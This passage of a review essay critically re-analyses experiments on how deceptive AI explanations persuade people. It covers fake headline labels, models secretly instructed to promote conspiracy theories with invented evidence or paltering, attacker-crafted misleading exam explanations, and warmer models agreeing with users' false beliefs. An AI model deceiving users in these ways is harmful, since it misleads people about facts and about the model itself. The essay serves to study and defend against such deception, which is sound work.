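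Even then, the average rating for false headlines stayed below 3, the middle of the scale. On average, the explanations made people less sure that false headlines were false, but didn't convince them that the headlines were true. The experiment measured belief only immediately after people read the feedback, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

The 2024 preprint by Danry and colleagues reports a second arm of the experiment, in which 610 other people rated trivia such as "K is worth four points in Scrabble". Wrong labels had a larger effect here. By the same arithmetic, they raised the average rating of false statements from 2.29 to 3.48, which is past the middle of the scale. Adding explanations made no detectable difference, as the average with them was 3.47.

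Danry and colleagues suggest that people are less invested in trivia, so a label alone is enough to persuade them. This is plausible, but the explanations for trivia were also often poor. For example, GPT-3 disputed the claim that the Empire State Building has more than 70 lifts by writing that it has only 44, which does little more than repeat the label. The trivia results are a good reason not to assume that an explanation always makes a false answer more convincing.

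### Bad logic as a warning sign

Danry and colleagues sorted the explanations by logical validity, calling an explanation valid if the label had to be right whenever the explanation was true. For the false headline that Anthony Fauci, the American health official, had won the Nobel Peace Prize, GPT-3 wrote that he had received an honour for his research on HIV. This explanation is invalid because the honour could have been something other than the Nobel Peace Prize. The claim that Biden had never visited troops in Poland is valid because, if it were true, the headline it accompanied would have to be false.

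Participants believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (−0.35, p = 0.02). For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to recognise bad arguments could make them more resistant to deceptive AI.

The evidence for this is limited because the many ratings cover few false headlines. According to the preprint's list, 11 of the 28 headlines were false. Four of these had a valid deceptive explanation, and the other seven had an invalid one. One of the invalid explanations defended the story that former vice president Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay, while one of the valid ones defended the story that Michelle Obama thought she and her husband deserved seats on the Supreme Court. People may have resisted the Cheney story because it is harder to believe, regardless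 of its explanation. To isolate the effect of validity, researchers would need a valid and an invalid explanation for the same headline.

According to its text, the published analysis covers only people who saw explanations, but its table lists all 11,780 ratings, including those from people who saw labels alone. So it is unclear exactly what the researchers compared the invalid explanations with.

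An unplanned analysis in the preprint gives the idea some support. Danry and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate how strongly the public would think each explanation backed up its label. Deceptive explanations with higher scores changed belief more, for both true and false headlines. The likely believability of the statements had no detectable effect. But the scores came from a language model rather than readers, and they covered the same few headlines.

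Even if people notice bad logic, this protects them only against badly argued deception. An argument can be valid when its premises are false, so a model can argue validly for any verdict by inventing a fact that settles the question. For example, "the headline is false" follows from "Biden has never visited troops in Poland", and even a reader trained in logic can catch the error only by knowing, or finding out, where Biden went.

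### Who was more easily persuaded

Danry and colleagues also tested whether cognitive reflection, the tendency to question one's first answer, might protect people. They measured it with three questions like the one about the bat and ball. Earlier research had found that people who score well on such questions are better at recognising fake news. In this experiment, the scores made no significant difference to the effect of wrong labels, with or without explanations. Three questions are a crude measure, though, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

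People who trusted the AI more were more affected by wrong labels. For each additional standard deviation of trust, the effect of a wrong label on belief in false headlines was about 0.35 points larger. Adding an explanation didn't change this relationship. Participants answered the trust questions at the end of the experiment, so accepting the AI's verdicts may have led them to report more trust, rather than trust having made them more vulnerable.

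The most surprising result concerns knowledge. Danry and colleagues report that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic "might even be more susceptible" to deceptive explanations of false headlines (+0.18, p = 0.02), and suggest overconfidence as the cause. But this figure, too, is only one term in a regression. Adding all the terms gives the relationship between self-rated knowledge and belief in false headlines:

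- wrong label alone: −0.11 − 0.05 = −0.16 points for each standard deviation of knowledge
- wrong label with explanation: −0.11 − 0.05 − 0.07 + 0.18 = −0.05 points

People who felt knowledgeable did not believe the false headlines more than others did. They had a small advantage when they saw only a wrong label, and most of it disappeared when they also saw an explanation. This result is worrying if it holds up, but it came from one of several exploratory tests. Participants also rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, and reading a confident explanation may make people feel they know the topic.

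### Whether deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones

The titles of the 2024 and 2025 versions both claim that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones. To test this, Danry and colleagues compared how far people's ratings moved after each. On false headlines, ratings moved by 0.39 points after an honest explanation and 0.68 after a deceptive one. On true headlines, they moved by 0.54 and 0.94 points, respectively. Both differences are statistically significant, but the researchers had not preregistered the comparison.

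The measure also favours deceptive explanations, because most people's first ratings were already on the right side. If someone rates a false headline 1.5, an honest explanation can lower the rating by only half a point, while a deceptive one can raise it by 3.5. To see how much this matters, we can estimate the average rating before the feedback. False headlines averaged 1.61 after an honest explanation. If nearly everyone who changed their rating followed the AI's recommendation, the average before it was about 1.61 + 0.39 = 2.00. The ratings after deceptive explanations give 2.64 − 0.68 = 1.96, which is almost the same, so the assumption seems reasonable. For true headlines, the two estimates are 3.23 and 3.30.

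The table divides the movement by the room available. This is roughly the weight of advice, calculated from averages.

| | Average before | Room to move | Movement | Share of the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, honest explanation | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 39% |
| False headline, deceptive explanation | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.68 | 23% |
| True headline, honest explanation | 3.25 | 1.75 | 0.54 | 31% |
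| True headline, deceptive explanation | 3.25 | 2.25 | 0.94 | 42% |

On this measure, deceptive explanations were more persuasive for true headlines but less persuasive for false ones. The shares are rough, because averages don't show how many people were already at the end of the scale, and dividing by the room left on the scale can make small changes look large. But they are enough to show that the claim depends on how one measures persuasion.

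Ratings might also move further after deceptive explanations for a simpler reason. People's first ratings were mostly right, so honest feedback mostly agreed with them and gave them little reason to change their answers. Danry and colleagues suggest instead that deceptive explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as fake news does, but they did not test this.

An earlier experiment by the same team had a different result. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing* (2022), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 128 people rate 14 headlines before and after seeing an explanation, then converted the ratings into accuracy scores.

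| | Before | After an honest explanation | After a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |
| True headlines | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |

Averaged over the two rows, honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 points and deceptive ones lowered it by about 24, which fits the title. But the rows differ greatly. For true headlines, honest explanations had a much larger effect than deceptive ones (31 points against 11), whereas in the 2025 study deceptive explanations had the larger effect on true headlines. With only 14 headlines, a few unusual ones could produce such a reversal. This experiment also had no group that saw labels without explanations, so it can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the labels. People's accuracy was about the same whether the explanations were attributed to a human fact-checker or an AI one (56.1%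 and 57.6%), so the persuasion did not depend on people thinking the explanations came from an AI.

Together, the three versions give good evidence that deceptive explanations can persuade people, but only weak evidence that they persuade better than honest ones. A fairer comparison of the two would use claims people are unsure about, so that belief has about as much room to rise as to fall.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

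*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that used claims of this kind with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model secretly instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. A separate fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

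A conversation differs in several ways from an explanation attached to a prediction. It is much longer, averaging 35 claims in these experiments, while the headline explanations had only a sentence or two. The person can also object, and the model can answer the objection. The conversations had no separate label, so no participant saw only the verdict "this theory is true", and the results can't show how much the reasons added to it. Finally, the model argued for a position because the researchers had told it to, rather than to explain a prediction. Participants didn't know this and had reason to think the model was giving them its own assessment of the evidence, so they could be misled about the model as well as the theory.

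The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Average belief started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points among people whose model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 among those whose model argued against it. The sizes of these two effects did not differ statistically significantly (p = 0.23). Standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, followed the instructions just as often and had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Arguing for the truth gave the model no detectable advantage in changing average belief in either experiment.

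In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Costello and colleagues think the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind. But a lack of room could again explain part of this difference. The average participant started slightly above the middle of the scale, and someone who starts at 65, for example, can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

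People also liked the misleading model better. They rated its arguments 4.11 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.84 for the model that argued against the theory. They found it more collaborative and said it told them more that they hadn't heard before. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. The researchers point out that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued against the theory was also questioning their judgement. Whatever the cause, a company would not have learned from satisfaction ratings that its model was misleading people.

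The participants were undecided, so these results do not show whether a model could persuade a firm sceptic. Nor do they show how long the changes last. The experiments also had no group that discussed an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues relied instead on earlier research, in which such conversations changed belief very little.

People's stated willingness to post about their theory online followed a different pattern. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing arguments against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After hearing arguments for it, that proportion rose by less than 9 points with two of the models (p ≈ 0.06 for each) and did not detectably change with a third. People may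 hesitate to post something that could embarrass them, even when they have come to believe it. Nobody actually posted anything, so these results show only what people said they would do.

### Correcting the deception

After the final questions, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted in another conversation. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. One participant suspected that the government was spreading chemicals from aeroplanes to control behaviour. That participant's belief rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction.

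This is encouraging, because people often hold on to false beliefs after a correction. But these corrections were made in ideal conditions. They came within minutes, addressed the specific claims each person had heard, and began with an admission that the model had deceived them. The admission alone might have lowered belief. Outside the laboratory, people may never learn that a conversation was misleading, and no one else may know what it contained. The correction also lowered belief less than an honest conversation did. In the first experiment, people who received the correction ended 5.8 points below their starting belief, while those whose model had argued against the theory from the outset ended 12.1 points below.

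### Telling the model to be accurate

Preventing the deception would be better than correcting it. In the third experiment, 818 people talked to standard GPT-4o with an added instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. To test whether it followed the instruction, the researchers used another AI system to check its claims against the web.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
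|---|---|---|
| False claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Change in belief after arguments for the theory | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief after arguments against the theory | −12.9 | −11.0 |

The instruction removed most of the model's power to promote conspiracy theories and had no detectable effect on its power to argue against them. This is partly because the model refused to support the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

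Costello and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to such refusals, but their figures suggest a more even split. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64% of the earlier effect. Weaker persuasion therefore accounts for about 4.3 points of the fall from 11.9 to 4.6, and refusals for the other 3. This split is approximate, because the model may have refused mainly on the least plausible theories.

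The researchers present the instruction as a proof of concept, since anyone who wanted to deceive people would leave it out. A safeguard that users can't remove has to be part of the model. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told four leading models of the time to promote the theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted them in 88–97% of conversations and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21.4% and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions.

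Arguments made of mostly accurate claims could still mislead people. Even with the instruction, the model raised belief by 4.6 points on average, though about 94% of its claims passed as not clearly false. In each of the first three experiments, belief also rose in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points respectively. Costello and colleagues describe this as paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, for example by stressing suspicious facts and leaving out the context that would explain them. The vaccine story similarly mentions two processes that manufacturers really do use. A person who looked up each statement in such an argument would find nearly all of them true.

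## What makes a wrong explanation believable

A reader can detect a misleading argument made of true facts only by noticing that the facts don't support the conclusion. Long before language models could write explanations, psychologists knew that people often miss this.

### Irrelevant science

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact, such as the capital of Connecticut, overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation gave a cause, such as people's trouble taking the viewpoint of someone who knows less. A bad one only restated the finding, much like asking to use a photocopier "because I have to make copies". Some explanations of both kinds also mentioned brain scans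 and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to the reasoning.

The researchers tested 81 people without training, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations, but adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the untrained people and the students. It didn't have this effect on the experts, who liked good explanations less when they contained neuroscience.

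*The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* found little evidence that brain images have unusual influence, although some commentators had blamed them for the effect. It also noted that Weisberg and colleagues had not tested such images. In a later experiment, reported in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015), irrelevant neuroscience text raised people's ratings, and adding a brain image made no further difference. Other studies ruled out the extra length as the cause. A 2024 meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments and about 13,800 people confirmed the effect but found that it was mild among lay people.

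*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports a partial exception. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 students of biology and biochemistry each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2. Adding an irrelevant neuroscience sentence lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed that of the bad one (−0.04 to 0.07). These students knew some science and all judged the same finding, so the result may not hold for other people or other findings.

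Väth and colleagues then ran an online study in which 430 people rated up to four explanations each, drawn from 18 findings. As in the original experiment, people with less expertise gave higher ratings to explanations that included irrelevant neuroscience. But the increase was not significantly larger for bad explanations than for good ones. The neuroscience seems to have made explanations in general more attractive to these people, rather than hiding the faults of bad ones.

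The published regression shows how large the effect was. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a person's expertise exceeds the average. Then, in log-odds of giving a higher rating:

- effect of a real explanation in place of a restatement = 0.70
- effect of the irrelevant sentence = 0.33 − 0.45z

For someone with only a high school diploma, z is about −0.84, and the irrelevant sentence has an effect of roughly 0.70, as large as that of a real explanation. For a postdoc or professor in neuroscience, z is about 1.91 and the effect is −0.53. These figures are approximate because they depend on the model's assumption that the effect changes evenly from one level of expertise to the next.

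Expertise protected people against the irrelevant sentence, but experts were not detectably better than others at telling real explanations from restatements. On a scale from −3 to 3, the real explanations averaged only 0.89 and the restatements 0.20. Ratings differed about as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations. Researchers who use only a few examples can therefore easily mistake a peculiarity of those examples for a general effect. This is also a problem for Danry and colleagues' study, which used 11 false headlines.

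The psychological findings in these experiments were true, so the experiments show that technical detail can make people more satisfied with a bad explanation, but not that it makes them believe a false claim. If it does both, language models could easily make false answers more believable, because they can add technical detail to any answer with little extra computation. The terms "lyophilization" and "chromatography" may have made the vaccine story more believable, although nobody has tested the story without them.

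### Simple explanations

A sentence about the frontal lobe makes an explanation longer without adding a cause. The number of causes also affects how people judge an explanation. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, studied this with invented diseases on an alien planet, so that people couldn't rely on medical knowledge. In one example, an alien has sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, and two others cause one each. When students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation.

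That choice is reasonable, because having two diseases at once is usually rarer than having one. In the next experiment, 144 students also learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 268 and 280 had the others. Assuming that the diseases occur independently:

- probability of the single disease = 50/750 ≈ 6.7%
- probability of both other diseases = (268/750) × (280/750) ≈ 13.3%

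Two diseases are twice as likely as one here. Across all the versions, however, students chose as if they had started out believing that the simpler explanation was about four times as likely as the other (95% interval 2.3 to 6). Lombrozo's result amounts to this formula:

odds of choosing the single disease ≈ 4 × (probability of the single disease / probability of both others)

In this version the formula gives 4 × ½ = 2, so about two thirds of students should choose the less likely explanation. Even when the two diseases were ten times as likely as the single disease, more than a third of students chose the single disease. Each version had only 18 students, so the factor of four is more reliable than the percentage for any one version.

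Poor arithmetic does not seem to be the main reason students chose the single disease. Lombrozo also gave them a separate problem that required the same calculation, and 69% solved it. Those who did were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the two diseases. Some students who chose the single disease said it was the more probable explanation, so they seem to have treated simplicity as evidence of truth.

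In a third experiment, people saw which individual aliens had tested positive instead of reading the totals. Committing to a simple but unlikely explanation could lead them to overestimate how common its cause was, so a false explanation might distort people's memory of the evidence against it. In a fourth experiment, people chose the complex explanation despite their preference for simplicity when the information clearly showed that it was more likely.

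Later research has not always found that people prefer fewer causes. Liquin and Lombrozo (2019), in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, tested 544 adults. They strongly preferred fewer causes when either one cause or two could explain two separate effects, as with Treda. The preference was modest when one cause or two joint causes could explain a single effect, and it reversed with another arrangement of causes. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, a study of apps that assess medical symptoms, notes that people tend to prefer simple explanations in laboratory experiments but have found complex ones more satisfying in experiments in natural settings. According to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also prefer explanations that are longer, include more causal factors, or add an empty label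 for the thing they explain.

The preference for more causal factors contradicts Lombrozo's result, but the preference for longer explanations doesn't, because a long text can describe a single cause. We therefore can't conclude that a simple explanation of an AI's wrong answer will generally convince people more than a complex one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on political slant, people changed their answers more often after the detailed explanation than after the brief one.

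### Misleading explanations of exam answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, looked at several features of AI explanations at once. They were interested in what an attacker could do by controlling a system's explanations without changing its answers. They had a language model write explanations for answers to multiple-choice exam questions and varied four things:

- the reasoning, which could for example proceed by analogy, go step by step, or list the factors that favoured the answer
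- the evidence, which could be citations and statistics, equations, or neither
- the tone, which could be neutral, flattering or sympathetic
- the format, which could be plain text or text with visual emphasis, such as bullet points

The 205 participants came from an American university and a crowdwork site. Each was assigned 40 questions in random order. Ten had a right answer and a valid explanation, and 30 had a wrong answer and a misleading explanation. Participants rated their trust in each explanation from 1 to 7 and gave a reason for the rating.

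One question was about what keeps food out of the larynx (the voice box) during swallowing. The AI chose "upward movement of the epiglottis". To explain its choice, it compared the epiglottis to a lid over the airway and cited a physiology textbook. The comparison is fair, but it undermines the answer, because the epiglottis folds down to cover the airway. A reader who misses this sees a wrong answer supported by an accurate comparison and a real textbook.

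Fan and colleagues' main measure is the trust miscalibration gap:

gap = average trust in misleading explanations of wrong answers − average trust in honest explanations of right answers

The gap is zero if people trust both kinds of explanation equally, positive if they trust the misleading ones more, and negative if they can tell the difference.

The table shows average trust by the reason people gave for each rating. Each percentage is the share of ratings for which people gave that reason.

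| Reason given | Wrong answers | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 (65.0%) | 4.59 (64.5%) | −0.06 |
| Their own knowledge | 4.47 (19.9%) | 5.76 (24.6%) | −1.29 |
| Their trust or distrust of AI | 4.03 (14.4%) | 3.98 (10.6%) | +0.05 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the first row, where people relied on the explanation and trusted it almost equally whether the answer was right or wrong (p = 0.253). The p-value alone doesn't prove the averages equal, but the 95% interval for the difference runs only from −0.05 to 0.18, with positive values meaning more trust when the answer was right. Any real difference within this row is therefore probably small on a seven-point scale.

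A bigger problem is how the ratings were sorted into rows. They were sorted by the reason people gave, which could change with every question, so one person's ratings could fall in several rows. Fan and colleagues count the option "I am confident in the answer, regardless of the explanation" as prior knowledge. Someone who recognised a right answer would naturally choose this option and give a high rating. But it hardly fits someone who recognised that the answer was wrong, and they might instead have chosen the option that the explanation was unconvincing. Because the reasons depended partly on whether the answer was right, sorting the ratings by reason could hide or exaggerate people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

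Across all the ratings, people trusted explanations of right answers about 0.37 points more than explanations of wrong ones. The abstract's claim of "nearly identical trust" therefore fits the first row better than the whole experiment. Still, this difference gives people little protection, because their average trust in the misleading explanations was above the middle of the scale.

Participants also rated how much they trusted the explanation, not whether they accepted the answer, so the ratings don't show what people would have done. A person who knew how the epiglottis moves could have approved of the lid comparison and rejected the conclusion. And since nobody saw a wrong answer without an explanation, the experiment can't show how much trust the explanations added. Danry and colleagues included that comparison in their experiment on news headlines, and found that most of the harm came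 from the wrong label.

Fan and colleagues also screened the explanations. They used other language models to score how trustworthy each one seemed, then removed the lowest-scoring ones and any that contained obvious inventions. An attacker might do the same, so the screening makes sense in a study of deliberate deception. But the results probably overstate how convincing a model's explanations are when it simply makes a mistake.

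### Citations people can't check

In nearly every subject, people trusted explanations with citations and statistics more than those with neither. In mathematics and logic, equations raised trust about as much. A citation, like irrelevant neuroscience, can make an explanation look as though an expert wrote it, even if the source doesn't support the answer.

This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that people relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources. The results may differ because Fan and colleagues' participants had little chance to check. To keep people's attention on the task, the survey displayed a warning whenever somebody left the page, and the researchers excluded nine people who left more than five times. Under these conditions, a citation could only make an explanation seem more authoritative. Outside the experiment, somebody could look up the epiglottis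 in the textbook.

Readers may not open the sources a chatbot cites, and those sources may not exist. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (Eickhoff, 2026) describes a person with early-stage cancer who asks a chatbot about alternative clinics and receives a polished answer with footnotes that lead nowhere. Eickhoff writes that a team of seven researchers found roughly this when they tested chatbots. A reader who sees the footnotes but doesn't follow them may trust the answer more than if it had none.

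Fan and colleagues suggest that a system should check each citation and number and mark it as verified or unverifiable. They did not test this, and an experiment on health advice gives some reason to doubt that these marks would be enough.

### Conversation and verification

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the assistant answered more conversationally.

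Liao and Sundar think that a conversational manner weakens people's assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Sundar adds that the answers seem tailored to the person's question. Either effect could explain the result. But every answer in the experiment was false, so the experiment doesn't show whether a conversational manner makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or makes both more credible by the same amount.

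The researchers also compared four ways of prompting people to check the answer:

- a small icon warned that the information might be wrong
- a verification button had to come first, and people could not continue until they clicked it
- a verification button was available, but people could ignore it
- there was no icon or button

Seeing the icon for a verification button did not lower people's trust in the system unless they clicked the button. When verification was optional, nearly half of the participants used it.

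Some of those who chose to click may have already doubted the claim, which could explain part of the difference between them and the others. The compulsory button avoids this problem because the researchers decided who had to use it, but the university's article doesn't report its effect separately or give the size of any effect. Checking still plausibly helps, because people who check a false claim learn something about that claim, while people who see a general warning learn only that some answers are wrong. The marks that Fan and colleagues propose would be more informative than a general warning icon because they would identify particular citations, but people would still have to notice them and care.

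AI models that sound friendly may also give less accurate answers. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes research by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher, who retrained five AI models to sound warmer. The warmer versions were significantly more likely to make factual errors and to agree with users' false beliefs. The experiment tested the models, not their users. But if Liao and Sundar's result extends to warmth, the training that makes a model less accurate could also make people more likely to believe it.

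### Neutral and emotional language

Fan and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion about tone. In most subject areas, people trusted neutral explanations more than flattering or sympathetic ones, and the researchers conclude that misleading explanations work best when they resemble expert communication.

Both results can be right. An assistant can answer conversationally without flattering anyone, and a sympathetic remark that suits a question about cancer may seem odd in an explanation of a textbook question. Marusich and colleagues similarly found that extremely persuasive language did not make people more likely to follow an AI's predictions than neutral language did. People may resist language that is obviously meant to win them over, but not a style that just makes the exchange feel natural. This is a guess, because no single experiment has compared all these styles on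 the same questions.

Fan and colleagues' evidence on tone is also weaker than their conclusion suggests. They combined the four features into 126 strategies and ranked them by the trust miscalibration gap, but reported no significance tests for the ranking. Six of the top ten strategies used a neutral tone, although they write that nearly all the top strategies did. About half of the bottom ten also used a neutral tone.

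Each of the 126 strategies had on average about 45 ratings for wrong answers and 15 for right ones. Strategies with equations had fewer, because the researchers used equations only for questions in mathematics and logic. Strategies with equations also make up half of the top ten and all of the bottom ten. An average based on few ratings can easily land at either end of a ranking by chance, so each strategy's position means very little. The broad advantage of citations is more credible, because it appeared in nearly every subject.

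Visual emphasis raised trust when the subject was mathematics or logic, but made little difference otherwise. Similarly, in the research on neuroscience, adding a brain image to the text had no effect.

### Difficult questions

The kind of question affected trust more than the wording did. The table compares trust in explanations of wrong and right answers by difficulty and by subject. (GPT-4o judged how difficult the questions were. Two of the figures for right answers, those for medium and hard questions, follow from the published regression.)

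| Questions | Wrong answers | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 | −0.09 |
| Hard | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 | −0.08 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
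| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

On easy questions, people trusted misleading explanations much less than honest ones. On hard questions, they trusted the misleading ones slightly more (p = 0.009). This fits the verifiability account, because a person who can work out the answer can compare the explanation with it. Misleading explanations are therefore most convincing on the questions people have most reason to ask an AI.

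People trusted wrong answers least in politics and history. Fan and colleagues explain the differences between subjects by separating "fact-driven" ones, such as medicine and business, from those that depend more on logic or interpretation. However, many history exam questions are also about facts. A simpler explanation is that participants knew more about history and politics than about physiology or business. The questions in some subjects may also have been easier. The researchers analysed subject and difficulty separately, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

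The positive gaps deserve some caution because the tests comparing subject areas treat every rating as independent, although each person gave dozens, and because the mix of questions differed across subject areas. Mathematics and logic had about five ratings of wrong answers for every rating of a right one, compared with two and a half in business. It is safer to conclude that people could hardly tell honest explanations from misleading ones on hard questions than that they preferred the misleading ones.

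### Education, age and trust in AI

Fan and colleagues also conclude that younger people, less educated people and people who already trust AI are the most vulnerable, but their averages support only part of this conclusion.

| Participants | Wrong answers | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma | 4.37 | 4.63 | −0.26 |
| Some college, or an associate degree | 4.54 | 4.73 | −0.19 |
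| Bachelor's degree | 4.38 | 4.94 | −0.56 |
| Master's degree | 4.38 | 4.97 | −0.59 |
| Aged 18–24 | 4.49 | 4.63 | −0.14 |
| Aged 55–64 | 4.75 | 5.32 | −0.57 |
| Somewhat distrusted AI beforehand | 3.86 | 4.40 | −0.54 |
| Somewhat trusted AI beforehand | 4.80 | 5.12 | −0.32 |

People with a high school diploma trusted misleading explanations no more than people with a master's degree did, but they trusted honest explanations less, so they were worse at telling the two apart. A designer who read only the researchers' conclusion might try to make less educated users more suspicious, but those users lack a reason to trust the right answers.

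The claim that older people are more sceptical has a similar problem. People aged 55 to 64 trusted misleading explanations more than any other age group. They had a larger gap between their trust in honest and misleading explanations because they trusted honest ones even more. People aged 65 and over did give misleading explanations low ratings, but only five participants were in that group. Age and education probably overlap too, since 84 of the 205 participants were under 25 and some may still have been studying.

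There is better evidence that people who already trust AI find its misleading explanations more believable. In Fan and colleagues' survey, people who somewhat trusted AI beforehand rated misleading explanations 4.80, compared with 3.86 among those who somewhat distrusted it. Danry and colleagues found a similar link in their headline experiment, but they measured trust afterwards. However, some people may simply tend to give high ratings on any trust question, and the participants who somewhat trusted AI beforehand also rated honest explanations more highly.

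Repeated exposure to wrong answers had little effect on trust. Although about three quarters of the answers were wrong, trust fell by only 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the whole survey. Trust did drop to nearly 2 after people had "detected" ten misleading explanations in a row. But any rating from 1 to 3 counted as a detection, and a person who gives ten low ratings in a row is likely to give an eleventh whatever the explanation says. The streaks may therefore show only that some people distrusted nearly everything.

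### Which factors recur

Of the things that might protect people from believing a wrong explanation, knowledge of the subject has the broadest support. Irrelevant neuroscience appealed less to experts in both the original experiment and the online replication, and Fan and colleagues' participants did best on easy questions. Knowledge seems to help when it lets a person judge the particular claim. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, feeling knowledgeable about a headline's topic gave people little protection once they saw an explanation.

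The appearance of expertise is another recurring factor. Dozens of experiments found that irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more satisfying, and Fan and colleagues found something similar for citations. Nearly all this evidence consists of ratings, so it is much less certain how often a technical term or citation leads people to act on a wrong answer they would otherwise have rejected.

In two of the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more easily misled, but neither experiment shows that trust was the cause. Evidence that a conversational manner makes false claims more credible comes mainly from Liao and Sundar's experiment. Evidence for the advantage of a neutral tone comes from Fan and colleagues' ratings, with some indirect support from Marusich and colleagues. Evidence for the effects of age and education comes only from Fan and colleagues, and the effects look different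 when one separates trust in wrong answers from trust in right ones. Several psychological experiments have found that people prefer simple explanations, but this preference can reverse depending on how the causes are arranged, so the number of causes in an AI's explanation is a poor guide to whether people will believe it.
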